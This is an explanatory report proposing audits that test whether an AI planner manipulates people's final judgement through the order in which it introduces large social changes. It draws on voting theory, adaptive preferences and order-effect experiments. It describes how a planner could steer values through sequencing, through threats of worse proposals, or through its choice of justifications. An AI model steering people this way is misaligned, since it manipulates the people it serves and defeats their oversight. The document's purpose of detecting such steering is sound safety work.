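# Order-invariance audits: testing whether a planner steers people through the sequence of changes

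## What an order audit asks

An order-invariance audit, or order audit, is a proposed test for plans that make several large changes to how people live. Living with one change can alter what people care about, and so how they judge the next change and the finished result. Whoever sets the order may therefore have some influence over that final judgment. To measure this influence, an auditor compares how people would judge the finished result if the same changes had come in other orders. The proposal is mainly for advanced AI systems, which may one day draw up such plans and predict people's reactions better than people can.

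An invented region intends to adopt three things over a couple of decades: AI tutors for most of its schooling (T), AI companions for daily life (C), and AI delegates that vote for residents in local government (G). There are six possible orders, all ending with the three in place: TCG, TGC, CTG, CGT, GTC and GCT. In this example, the planner, the system that proposes the changes and their order, recommends CTG. By the time delegates come up for a decision, residents have spent years confiding in AI companions, and many younger residents have learned to read from an AI tutor. Letting a machine cast their vote may seem an obvious next step. If delegates had come first, the same people might have found the idea repellent, or accepted it and then grown wary of the companions.

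### Planning, judging and acting

Eric Drexler proposed what he calls an open agency as an alternative to the single AI agent, often imagined in discussions of advanced AI, that makes and carries out its own plans, perhaps in secret. In an open agency, generative models produce many candidate plans on request, and most are discarded. Independent critics compare the rest and help with the selection. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small actions, with budgets and schedules, while monitors report back so that the plan can be revised. These are roles, and Drexler notes that one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. People still choose between the plans. *Role Architectures* says this choice "is a human function", and the more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* assigns it to humans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.

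In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he has since marked as largely outdated, davidad proposed a similar division. He separated planning both from acting and from learning how the world works and what people want. Many real systems don't separate these stages. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe the AI agents now entering daily use as designed to take a user's broad goal, turn it into a plan and act on it. An order audit doesn't need most of Drexler's scheme, but someone other than the planner has to see the whole plan, including the order of its steps, before it begins.

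Human judgment is the weak point. davidad calls the informal ways humans evaluate even outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and he clearly thinks plans are harder to evaluate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the bottleneck as agents grow more capable, because people may have to evaluate outputs they cannot understand. One remedy it lists is to have two models argue while a human decides which made the better case. That could work well for hidden costs or faulty forecasts in the region's plan.

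A better forecast helps less when the difficulty lies with the person judging. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, takes up the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent or plunging into an unfamiliar culture. Such experiences change what a person values, and the person finds it hard, maybe impossible, to foresee fully how they will change. Living in a region with AI tutors, companions and delegates could well be such an experience. Someone who evaluates that region today does so with values that its future residents may not share, and a better forecast would not tell them what it is like to hold the residents' values.

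### What small steps hand to the planner

The natural remedy is to go slowly. People who cannot judge where a plan will end can at least judge the next step, live with it for a while, and use what they learn in the decision after that. This gives their values time to adjust. By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI that can stand in for human researchers to drive very rapid technological development, and at that speed a region might face its third upheaval before it had formed a view of the first. Gradual change allows step consent, which in this report means approval of a single change when it arrives, by the values people hold at that time.

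*If Anyone Builds It* argues, in "What if AI is developed only slowly", that slow integration "would very likely be catastrophic", since the AIs would keep improving and humans could not keep up with them indefinitely. If this is right, auditing the order of a plan would not help, because the audit is meant for a world in which people can still reject a plan.

Even in that world, going slowly gives the planner a new way to influence people, because splitting a plan into steps means somebody has to choose their order. The planner could search the six orders for the one after which residents are most likely to approve of the result. A planner that scores candidate plans by predicted approval will tend to favour orders that shift people's values towards approving, even if nobody intended it to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would cap how far and how fast a system may shift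 people's preferences, but two orders could both stay under those caps and still leave people with different values.

### The audit in one sentence

An order is one complete sequence of all the changes in the plan, so CTG is an order and C followed by T is only part of one. The endpoint is the state of the world once every change has been made. Endorsement is a person's or group's considered approval of the endpoint, judged by a stated set of values. The auditor has to state whose values these are, because residents who first hear of the plan and residents who grew up under it may disagree. Path dependence means that the result of a series of changes depends on the order in which they were made.

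An order audit tests whether people would still endorse the same endpoint if the same changes had come in any other order that practical constraints allow.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind on an AI planner. The order audit is a proposal that combines older methods from social choice theory (the study of how individual judgements combine into collective ones), welfare economics, causal inference and psychology with newer work on AI and changing preferences.

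The closest precedent for an order audit in AI testing is probably the consistency check. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking for contradictions between a model's decisions when those decisions are too good for humans to grade. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to semantically identical boards, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the criminal record. We can tell that something went wrong there without knowing the right bail decision. Similarly, an order auditor hopes to test the endorsement of an endpoint without first knowing whether the endpoint is good.

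Identical chess positions should always get the same valuation, but the analogy is limited because two populations with different histories may have learned different things and may have decent reasons to disagree about where they ended up. A mismatch between orders is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the planner did anything wrong.

More modest order tests exist. In *The Default Trap* (2026), experimenters reversed the order of a list of accounts shown to AI agents working on retail and airline tasks. Across six combinations of task domain and model, the share of agents that picked one particular option by default fell by between 63.3 and 98.3 percentage points. In one retail group, it fell from 96.7% to zero. The order of records in a list is very different from the order of changes in a society, but an auditor who asks AI critics to compare the region's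 six orders should probably shuffle the list.

### Three questions that get run together

People who worry that "the order matters" can mean that the order changes the final world, that it changes people's final values, or that the planner chose it for its expected effect on those values. Each claim requires different evidence.

An auditor first has to check that every order produces the same world. The region is stipulated to end up with tutors, companions and delegates whatever the order, but delegates who arrive first might vote on the rules for the tutors, and then the tutors at the end of GTC would differ from the tutors at the end of TCG. This matters because residents who disapprove of a different world have not changed their minds about the same one. Even when the final states match exactly, the paths to them can differ. *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021)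 gives an example in which a person is to take a developer job, get a bachelor's degree and move to the United States. Two orders of these steps lead to the same final state at different cost, because some steps make others easier. If the move comes first, for instance, the job change has three quarters of its usual cost. Without such reductions, every order would have the same cost. A sensible person would therefore care about the order in this example, even though nobody's values change.

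Values are harder to observe. The IPBES entry on *value change* defines it as any change in people's values or in the priority they give them in particular contexts, and its examples of influences include schooling, social practices and shocks such as pandemics. Technology also influences values. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's account, now more than fifty years old, in which societies acquire values, abandon them and redistribute them among their members, and technology helps cause these changes.

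Some experimental evidence is specific to AI. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice on real dilemmas in three rounds and fill in a standard values questionnaire in each. In the second round, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The models had instructions not to advocate any values or recommend a decision, but the people who chatted still moved towards personal over social values by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points relative to the readers. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

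The study covered only ten minutes with a chatbot, so it is no evidence of lasting change and tells us little about the effects of ten years with a companion. It does suggest that a system can move people's priorities without trying to persuade them of anything. It also gives auditors reason to be careful about timing, because a survey taken the week after the companions arrive may record a shift that would have faded by itself.

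A planner steers through sequence when it chooses an order because of what that order will do to people's later values or decisions. Suppose an auditor finds that residents endorse the endpoint after CTG and reject it after GTC. The planner may have picked CTG for that reason, or because companions were cheap and ready while delegates needed five years of legislation. The endorsement figures would be the same in either case. To tell which reason it had, the auditor needs evidence about the planner itself, such as what it was optimising for and which orders it considered and dropped. The auditor could also miss a failed attempt to steer people, because both orders would then lead to the same result.

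### When a change of values is legitimate

If the residents' final values do depend on the order of changes, whether that is bad depends on one's view of value change in general. Ammann's account is the most useful here. She distinguishes replacing a value (a meat-eater comes to think that animals count morally), adding one to those already held, and refining one (someone's idea of honesty grows from not telling lies to not misleading people). She argues that any of these is genuine value change only if the person could have taken a different path. Otherwise they are only developing values they already had in latent form. On this view, anyone whose values can change is somewhat open to path dependence, so an auditor should not be surprised to find some.

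Ammann's value change problem, described in the posts collected as *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, has two sides. AI systems should not cause value change illegitimately or prevent legitimate value change. Legitimacy depends on how a change came about. Asking whether the new values are better doesn't settle it, because the person who has changed now judges by the new ones. Ammann proposes self-determination as the criterion, meaning how far the person drives the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively, free to give up at any point. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Both end up loving jazz, but only the second case is troubling. The third picks it up from a recommendation algorithm,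 which Ammann finds neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The region's companions are probably most like this third case.

Whether people can determine their own values is an old puzzle, which Callard (2018) states as a dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If my new values follow from my old ones, I am only working out who I already was. If they do not, my agency did not produce the change: "I change, but I do not change myself." Her answer is that the new values can be a goal, so that a person acts for the sake of values they do not yet fully have. The attentive jazz listener is doing this, but a resident who finds themselves at ease with AI delegates after a sequence of changes somebody else designed may not be.

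Ammann herself says the criterion is a starting point, and the general problem is open. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that some changes of preference are easy to respect because the person has learned more. Genuine value change is harder to respect, since the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They may even be adaptive preferences, which shift to favour whatever situation a person is living in, even an oppressive one. Avoiding manipulation would require distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate change, and they say it is not obvious how to do that.

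Applying the self-determination criterion to one change at a time is natural, but it can miss whether residents had a say in the order of a planned sequence. The region could pass every time, with residents freely agreeing to companions, then to tutors, then to delegates, and having a real chance to stop at each step. They would still have had no say in the order, because nobody ever offered them more than one change at a time.

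## How order can decide an outcome when nobody's values change

Residents may approve of the region's final state after one order of changes and reject it after another, even if their values stay the same. When a group settles linked questions one at a time and stands by its earlier answers, the order of the questions can determine the result. An auditor should rule this out before concluding that living through the changes gave residents different values.

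### A tax that nobody wants

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) models an individual or a group that decides several linked yes-or-no propositions one at a time. The agent has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition alone. A decision-path is the order in which the propositions come up. At each step the agent follows its disposition, unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, which it then accepts even against its disposition. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule.

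The rule suits agents who must follow precedent, who would lose credibility by going back on a commitment, or who would find a reversal too expensive. Large changes to how people live are often too expensive to reverse, as when a region has handed most of its schooling to AI tutors.

List's main example, adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a government of three members who vote by majority on four proposals:

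| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three members agree that the government can afford two spending rises without a tax rise, but not three. Each member's views are therefore consistent, but the majority's views are inconsistent because they include three spending rises and no tax rise to pay for them.

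Suppose the tax comes up first, in January, and everyone votes against it. Education passes in February by two votes to one, and health does the same in March. In April two members also want more for defence, but the government has already committed to two spending rises and no new tax, so it has to turn defence down.

If the tax comes last, education, health and defence each pass by two votes to one, and the government then has to adopt a tax rise that all three members oppose.

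The four proposals can be voted on in 24 orders. If the tax comes last, all four pass. In any other order, the tax fails, and so does whichever spending rise comes last. This gives four possible outcomes, each produced by six orders, and whoever sets the order can choose among them. A chair who wants more for defence only has to put education or health after it.

The same thing could happen in the region. Suppose a majority supports each of the tutors, the companions and the delegates, but all three can't run together without a common file on every resident, which nobody wants. If the planner leaves the file until last, residents end up with it. An auditor who compared only the six orders of T, C and G would find nothing wrong, because all six lead to the file when it comes last. To catch the problem, the auditor has to treat the file as a separate change and vary its position too.

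### When the order matters

List proved that an agent can accept a proposition on one path and its negation on another if and only if its initial dispositions are inconsistent. Formally, δ(φ) = 1 if the agent is initially disposed to accept the proposition φ, and M(δ, Ω) is the set of propositions it has accepted by the end of the path Ω. Strong path dependence means that, for some φ, there are two paths Ω₁ and Ω₂ with φ ∈ M(δ, Ω₁) and ¬φ ∈ M(δ, Ω₂). This occurs exactly when the propositions in {φ : δ(φ) = 1} cannot all be true together.

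If the dispositions are inconsistent, some of them imply a proposition φ and others imply ¬φ, and whoever sets the order can choose which ones the agent considers first. If they are consistent, everything the agent accepts on any path follows from propositions that can all be true together, so no two paths can lead to contradictory conclusions.

List describes a man who is inclined to accept four claims: young people should be free to plan their own lives after school; if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; and if it does, it is justifiable. These claims are inconsistent, which can be hard to notice because none of them directly denies another. If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable, but if he starts with crime, he concludes that it is justifiable and ends up denying that young people should be free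 to plan their own lives.

An agent with consistent dispositions can still show a weaker kind of path dependence, reaching a conclusion on one path and leaving the question open on another. This happens if and only if the agent's dispositions imply something that the agent is not disposed to accept. A fully rational individual avoids both kinds.

A group of fully rational individuals may reach different outcomes on different paths, as the government example shows, and the problem isn't specific to majority voting. List proved that no rule for combining members' views can guarantee the same outcome on every path if it allows members to hold any complete and consistent set of views, gives every member equal weight, and reaches a verdict on every proposition.

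Three members are enough to show why. Suppose one member accepts P, Q and "P and Q", one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" then each have two supporters, so a rule based only on the number of supporters must treat these three claims alike. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, the group must still take a side on every question, so it accepts "P and Q" while denying P. Either way, the group's dispositions are inconsistent, and some two orders will lead to opposite decisions.

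The proof depends on applying the same rule to each proposition separately. It doesn't cover members who vote on complete budgets, who might still disagree about which budget to choose but wouldn't end up with a tax they hadn't expected. The proof also depends on the priority-to-the-past rule, because a government that could reopen its decisions could drop a spending rise once it saw that a tax would follow. Even under these conditions, many sets of views give the same outcome on every path. List shows, for instance, that order doesn't affect majority voting when an odd number of members can be lined up from left to right so that each proposition's supporters all stand on one side of its opponents.

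### Voters who look ahead

The government's members voted for what they wanted at each step without considering the next one. Suppose the tax comes first again, so that defence would otherwise fail in April, and member 3 cares most about defence. She can vote against health in March, although she favours it, so that health fails and defence passes. Path dependence can therefore distort votes even when the order is fixed and undisputed. List also proved that under majority voting no single member can gain by voting insincerely if every order would give the same outcome. An auditor who has only the record of residents' votes at each step should therefore be cautious about treating it as a record of what they valued.

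Foresight can also take power away from whoever sets the order. Kleiner and Moldovanu (2021), in *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, summarise a classic result about voters who know each other's preferences, plan ahead and decide by simple majority. Such voters elect the Condorcet winner, an option that would beat every other in a two-way vote, whatever order the options come up in. Sometimes no such option exists because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then the order again affects which option wins.

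Dewatripont and Roland (1992), in *Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints*, found that voters' foresight can even help the agenda-setter. In their model, written with Eastern Europe's move to market economies in mind, a government wants to cut jobs and make people work harder in a bureaucracy or an industry, while conceding as little as possible to the workforce. Under majority rule, it can win a vote for a scheme that hurts the majority over time by threatening future proposals. A group that expects to be in the minority tomorrow makes concessions today, and the government uses that group's votes to take something from another group.

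Some invented numbers, much simpler than their model, show how this could work. Three equally large groups of workers each compare their total gain or loss over both periods:

| | No reform | Today's offer | Tomorrow's threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welders | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Clerks | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Drivers | 0 | +2 | +1 |

If today's offer fails, the government will propose tomorrow's scheme, and the clerks and drivers will pass it. The welders expect this, so they join the drivers in voting for today's offer, because losing 4 is better than losing 8. The offer passes with two thirds of the vote, although the welders and clerks, who also make up two thirds of the workforce, would both have been better off with no reform. This is one of the circular cases, since today's offer beats tomorrow's scheme, tomorrow's scheme beats no reform, and no reform beats today's offer.

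Nobody in this example is confused or changes their mind, which is a problem for step consent. A planner could win an honest majority at every step because people feared what it would propose if they refused. To judge how much weight that consent deserves, someone has to ask residents what they thought would happen if they said no.

### Committees and parliaments

Some evidence suggests that real groups are open to this kind of influence. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, came to the problem partly as members of a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft from a few hundred possibilities, by majority vote at a single meeting. Opinions were strong and divided, and the two had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that in some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's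 decision through the agenda alone, though they did not yet know how wide that range was. An agenda determines which options are compared as well as their order, so this evidence is not about order alone.

Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* came closer to isolating order. In its laboratory experiment, committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals, and in some cases a chair controlled the sequence. Chairs arranged it in their own favour. Members traded votes, which favoured early proposals whether or not a chair had set the sequence. Members did little to punish chairs who exploited their position, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did. Early proposals had an advantage because of vote trading, so an auditor who looked only for logical links between proposals would have missed it.

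Parliaments have long known that the order of votes matters. The economist Benny Moldovanu describes the German practice in a lecture, *Abstimmungen im Bundestag und in der Weimarer Republik* (2019). The Bundestag, the German parliament, votes on competing proposals one at a time and stops as soon as one wins a majority. By custom it takes the more extreme proposals first. Such a rule was first used in Bavarian courts, where judges who disagreed about a prison sentence voted on the longest proposed term first.

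The custom protects compromises. Suppose 40 members favour a left-wing bill, 25 a moderate one and 35 a right-wing one, and both wings rank the moderate bill second. Each member votes yes only on their favourite of the remaining bills. If the moderate bill is voted on first, it gets 25 votes and is eliminated, although it would have beaten the left-wing bill by 60 to 40 and the right-wing bill by 65 to 35. If either of the other bills is voted on first, that bill fails and the moderate one wins the next vote. A planner could therefore have a respectable reason to choose one order over another, even when it can predict that the order will affect the result.

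On 20 June 1991, the Bundestag voted on whether parliament and government should sit in Bonn or Berlin after reunification. One motion listed in the official record, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991), would have made Bonn the seat of both, with Berlin as the capital. Another, *Zur Erhaltung der Funktionsfähigkeit der parlamentarischen Demokratie* (1991), required only that parliament and government sit in the same place, and named neither city. This motion would have linked the two location decisions, much as the need for a tax linked the three spending rises. If members had accepted it first, a later choice of city for parliament would also have settled the government's location.

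Berlin won by 338 votes to 320, with one abstention and one invalid vote, according to the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Abstimmung über den Parlaments- und Regierungssitz* (2011). Ten members changing sides would have reversed the result, but a narrow margin doesn't show that the procedure decided it. That depends on how the same members would have voted under a different procedure. Kleiner and Moldovanu report that Wolfgang Leininger and Franz Pappi each tried to work this out in the early 1990s by reconstructing members' preferences from the recorded votes and simulating other voting procedures.

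This is probably the nearest thing to an order audit of a real political decision, but both reconstructions assume that members voted sincerely. If some voted tactically, as member 3 did over health, the reconstructed preferences are wrong and the simulations may be too. Anyone who tries to infer the region's values from its votes will have the same problem.

### Endorsement is a decision too

In most of these cases the order changed which proposals passed. The same problem can affect an order audit, which compares judgements of the same endpoint, because endorsing an endpoint is also a decision, and people usually make it after answering other questions.

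Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain framing effects, in which people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. Their main example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described the programmes in terms of lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain one, but when they described the same programmes to a second group in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

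Gold and List suppose that a person is inclined to accept two principles: that it isn't worth risking that nobody will be saved, and that it is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death. The first favours the certain programme and the second favours the gamble. If the options are described by how many lives are saved, the first principle comes to mind first, and the person chooses the certain programme before considering the second. If they are described by how many people die, the second principle comes to mind first and the person chooses the gamble.

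On this account, a framing effect requires two things. First, the order in which a person takes up the considerations must affect their verdict, which in the model can happen only if their dispositions are inconsistent. Second, different descriptions must lead people to take up the considerations in different orders, which Gold and List say needs more research. Their explanation fits the disease results, but those results don't show that people reason this way.

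If they do, something similar could happen in the region. After CTG, residents may reach the endpoint thinking first about the companions they have had for years, whereas after GTC they may think first about who governs them. The two populations might hold the same principles and still give opposite verdicts.

An auditor can test for this in two steps. The auditor first asks about each principle separately, putting each question to a different random sample so that one answer can't influence the next, and then asks for a verdict on the endpoint after raising the considerations in a random order. If the two populations agree on the separate questions, and their verdicts converge once they take the considerations in the same order, there is little reason to think their values differ. If they also disagree on the separate questions, the changes have probably altered what people value or believe.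 The test is rough, because an initial disposition is a person's view of a question considered in isolation, and someone who has lived with an AI companion for ten years may no longer be able to consider the question of AI delegates that way.

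## How earlier changes alter the judgement of later ones

The three members of List's government wanted the same things in April as in January, but residents who have spent five years with AI companions may no longer want what they wanted when they voted for the companions. If so, their view of the next change will depend partly on which changes came before it.

Welfare economics, which asks whether policies leave people better off, has traditionally set this problem aside by treating preferences as fixed. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker likens preferences that respond to the economy to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He thinks the rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed, and he proposes a rule for how preferences change.

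### Preferences that follow circumstances

If someone lives in the same situation x for long enough, their preferences settle down. Von Weizsäcker calls these settled preferences the preferences induced by x, and writes them ρ(x). His situations are mostly baskets of goods that one person consumes, but x could also stand for a region with AI companions. In his simplest model, people judge each period's options by the preferences that the previous period's situation induced.

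Preferences are adaptive if people who live at x and prefer y still prefer y to x after moving to y and settling there. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after settling there. Fixed preferences also meet this definition, because they never change.

Adaptive preferences can also leave people content wherever they are, so that people at A prefer A and people at B prefer B. Von Weizsäcker calls this the comparability problem, because it is unclear whose preferences should decide which is better. He wants economists to be able to recommend reforms rather than tell everyone to stay put, so he asks whether people could get from A to B in smaller steps that they would approve one at a time, and whether a similar route leads back. If only the route from A to B exists, he is prepared to call B better in a certain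 sense.

Such a route is an improving sequence. People prefer each situation in it to the one before, judged by the preferences that the earlier situation induced. Some invented scores show how the region could come to have AI delegates in this way:

| Values formed while living with | Score for neither | Score for companions only | Score for companions and delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 6 | 3 |
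| Companions only | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Companions and delegates | 2 | 6 | 9 |

At the start, residents would reject a package of companions and delegates, because they score it 3 and their current life 5. They would accept companions alone, which they score 6. After some years with companions, they score companions alone 7 and the full package 8, so they accept delegates too. Once their values have settled again, they score the package 9 and their old life 2. They approved every step and don't want to go back, even though they would have refused the full package at the start.

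Suppose the planner had proposed delegates first, and that residents at the start would have rated delegates without companions a 2. They would have said no, and the plan would have stopped. A planner that needs approval at every step therefore has to begin with companions.

The two approved votes are good evidence that residents wanted each step when it came, but no evidence that the same people would have accepted the end result at the outset. The auditor has to ask that question separately, before the first change, while some residents still hold the original values. Even then, the 3 may reflect ignorance of what delegates are like as much as it reflects anyone's values.

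Von Weizsäcker sees much the same pattern in markets and approves of it. Entrepreneurs launch products that most people would have rejected in advance, and people's preferences then change so that they are glad of them. He thinks a society that left such decisions to majorities would tend to stagnate, because adaptive preferences make people stick to what they have. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that people are wise every time they refuse a jump. But someone who dislikes a new product can usually choose not to buy it, whereas residents who lose the vote on delegates get them anyway.

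### Can approved steps lead in a circle?

If people could approve a move from A to B, then one from B to C, and then one from C back to A, their approval would be a poor sign of improvement. Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof that this cannot happen under one extra assumption. Let U(x; q) be how satisfied people with preferences q are in situation x. The assumption is that people are most satisfied with a situation once they have adjusted to it:

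U(x; ρ(x)) ≥ U(x; q) for any preferences q.

Take an improving sequence that starts at x₀ and moves to x₁. People approve the move by their old preferences, so U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)). Their preferences then catch up with the new situation, and by the assumption their satisfaction does not fall, so U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)). The same two things happen at every later step, which gives

U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < … < U(x_T; ρ(x_T)).

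In the region, residents' satisfaction rises from 5 to 6 when they choose companions, to 7 as they get used to them, and then to 8 and 9 with delegates. An improving sequence cannot end where it began, because people are more satisfied at the end than they were at the beginning.

The proof depends on comparing satisfaction under one set of values with satisfaction under another. Many people would doubt that a 7 by the old values and an 8 by the new ones are on the same scale. Von Weizsäcker offers longer proofs that need only rankings, but they also require that preferences change smoothly, that people always want more of every good, and that the preferences induced by different situations differ in a regular way.

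Adaptive preferences alone are not enough, as he shows with three options:

| Values formed at | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each row is a consistent ranking. The preferences are adaptive, since people at A want B and still prefer B to A once they get there, and the same is true of the moves from B to C and from C to A. Yet people can move from A to B to C and back to A, approving every move. No satisfaction scores of the kind in the short proof could fit this table, because they would have to rise at every step and then return to their starting value.

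Large social changes may resemble this table more than baskets of goods. A shopper can buy slightly more bread and slightly less wine, but a region either lets AI delegates vote or doesn't, and there may be few options in between. An auditor therefore can't rely on the longer proofs to rule out circles. As a simple precaution, the auditor can ask people at the endpoint whether they would now approve a move back to the start. If they would, the auditor can infer very little from the earlier approvals about whether life improved.

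Von Weizsäcker proves that a single fixed ranking exists when no sequence of improvements can lead back to its starting point and people's long-run choices don't depend on their initial preferences. The ranking puts y above x exactly when some improving sequence leads from x to y. An auditor might be tempted to use this ranking because it doesn't change with anyone's current values.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg warns that the ranking can put z above x even when people at x would refuse to move directly to z. A government that took the ranking to show what was truly better might impose z without their consent, much as a parent makes a child practise the piano. To avoid this, Vanberg points to another kind of individualism, which holds that people should be allowed to choose, whatever a ranking implies about their true interests.

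He also doubts what von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. That is plausible for learning the piano, but much less so for alcohol or tobacco, where somebody may welcome each drink and still wish, beforehand, never to acquire the habit. Choosing a whole sequence also doesn't imply judging its last state better than its first. The region's companions could turn out to be like the piano or like tobacco, and residents would approve the steps in either case.

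### A new rule as an argument

Hearing that a change has become law may be enough to affect people's view of the next one, even before they have lived with the first. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several ways this could happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 article in the Harvard Law Review.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* describes how people infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound, and so become readier to accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. It explains that this effect depends on the justification people perceive. Residents might believe that the region brought in companions because many people were lonely, which implies little about voting. But if they believe the region did it because machines understand people better than officials do, they are already partly persuaded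 to accept delegates.

A planner could influence later votes through the reasons it gives for an early change, without changing the order. An auditor who compares orders should keep the public justification for each change the same across them. Otherwise, a difference in people's final judgements may come from the justifications rather than the order.

Enacting one proposal can also make another look less extreme. In an example from The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, the choices are at first no handgun ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns, and a ban on all handguns, so the total handgun ban is at one extreme. Once the narrow ban has passed, the choices may become the narrow ban, the total handgun ban, and a ban on all firearms, which puts the total handgun ban in the middle. People who like to avoid extremes may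 then come to support it, although they have learned nothing new about handguns.

Some people support an early change because it will make later ones easier to accept. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban and supported a ban on assault weapons as a first step. Krauthammer called the assault weapons ban purely symbolic, but thought it would desensitise the public to regulation and so make later bans possible. He described this strategy in a newspaper column, whereas a planner that steered people through the sequence of changes in the same way might leave no such statement.

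Volokh's case rests on argument and examples, and the effect could be the opposite, since people who come to resent an early law might be less willing to accept the next. An auditor could test for the effect fairly cheaply by surveying residents after the vote on companions but before the first one goes into service. The survey would show how far the decision alone had changed their views about delegates.

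### Philosophers and runaway boxcars

Experiments can isolate the effect of order much more cleanly than historical cases can, though on a far smaller scale. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two stories about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

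Participants rated what the character did from 1, extremely morally good, to 7, extremely morally bad. The order of the two stories was random:

| Story | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Since 4 means neither good nor bad, people who read Switch first thought diverting the boxcar was mildly good, and people who read it second thought it was very slightly bad. Order had much less effect on Push. As a result, 24% of people rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Switch came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

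Apparently, people who have just condemned pushing a man to his death are less willing to excuse killing one with a switch, while people who have excused the switch mostly still condemn the push. A firm judgement shifts a less firm one towards it. If that holds for the region, the effect of the order depends heavily on which change residents already have strong views about. Suppose they firmly oppose AI delegates and have no settled opinion on companions. Asking about delegates first might lead them to oppose companions too, and asking about companions first might soften their opposition to delegates less than a planner would hope.

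Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to remove the effect. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to other versions of each story, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Those participants took about twice as long (a median of 98 seconds on the first story, against 49), but order affected them just as much. Philosophers were no less susceptible than the comparison group, even those who said they had expertise on these cases or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share rating the two stories equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. This was a larger swing than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

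The philosophers did no better on a version of the disease problem from the previous section. When the first question described the outcomes as deaths, 79% took the gamble, compared with 32% when it described them as lives saved. Answers to a second question with the opposite wording shifted toward the answers people had given to the first.

An auditor therefore can't remove order effects, whether or not they are mistakes, by asking a panel of ethicists to think hard. But the experiment involved only a minute and a half of thought about killing someone, so it doesn't show what weeks of discussion would do.

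Whether order also changes people's principles is less certain. In a 2012 study, the same researchers found that order influenced philosophers' views on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause a death as a side effect. In that study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order of stories and 46% after the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second, so the finding did not replicate. But only 66 of the philosophers were in the version of the experiment closest to the original, too few to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

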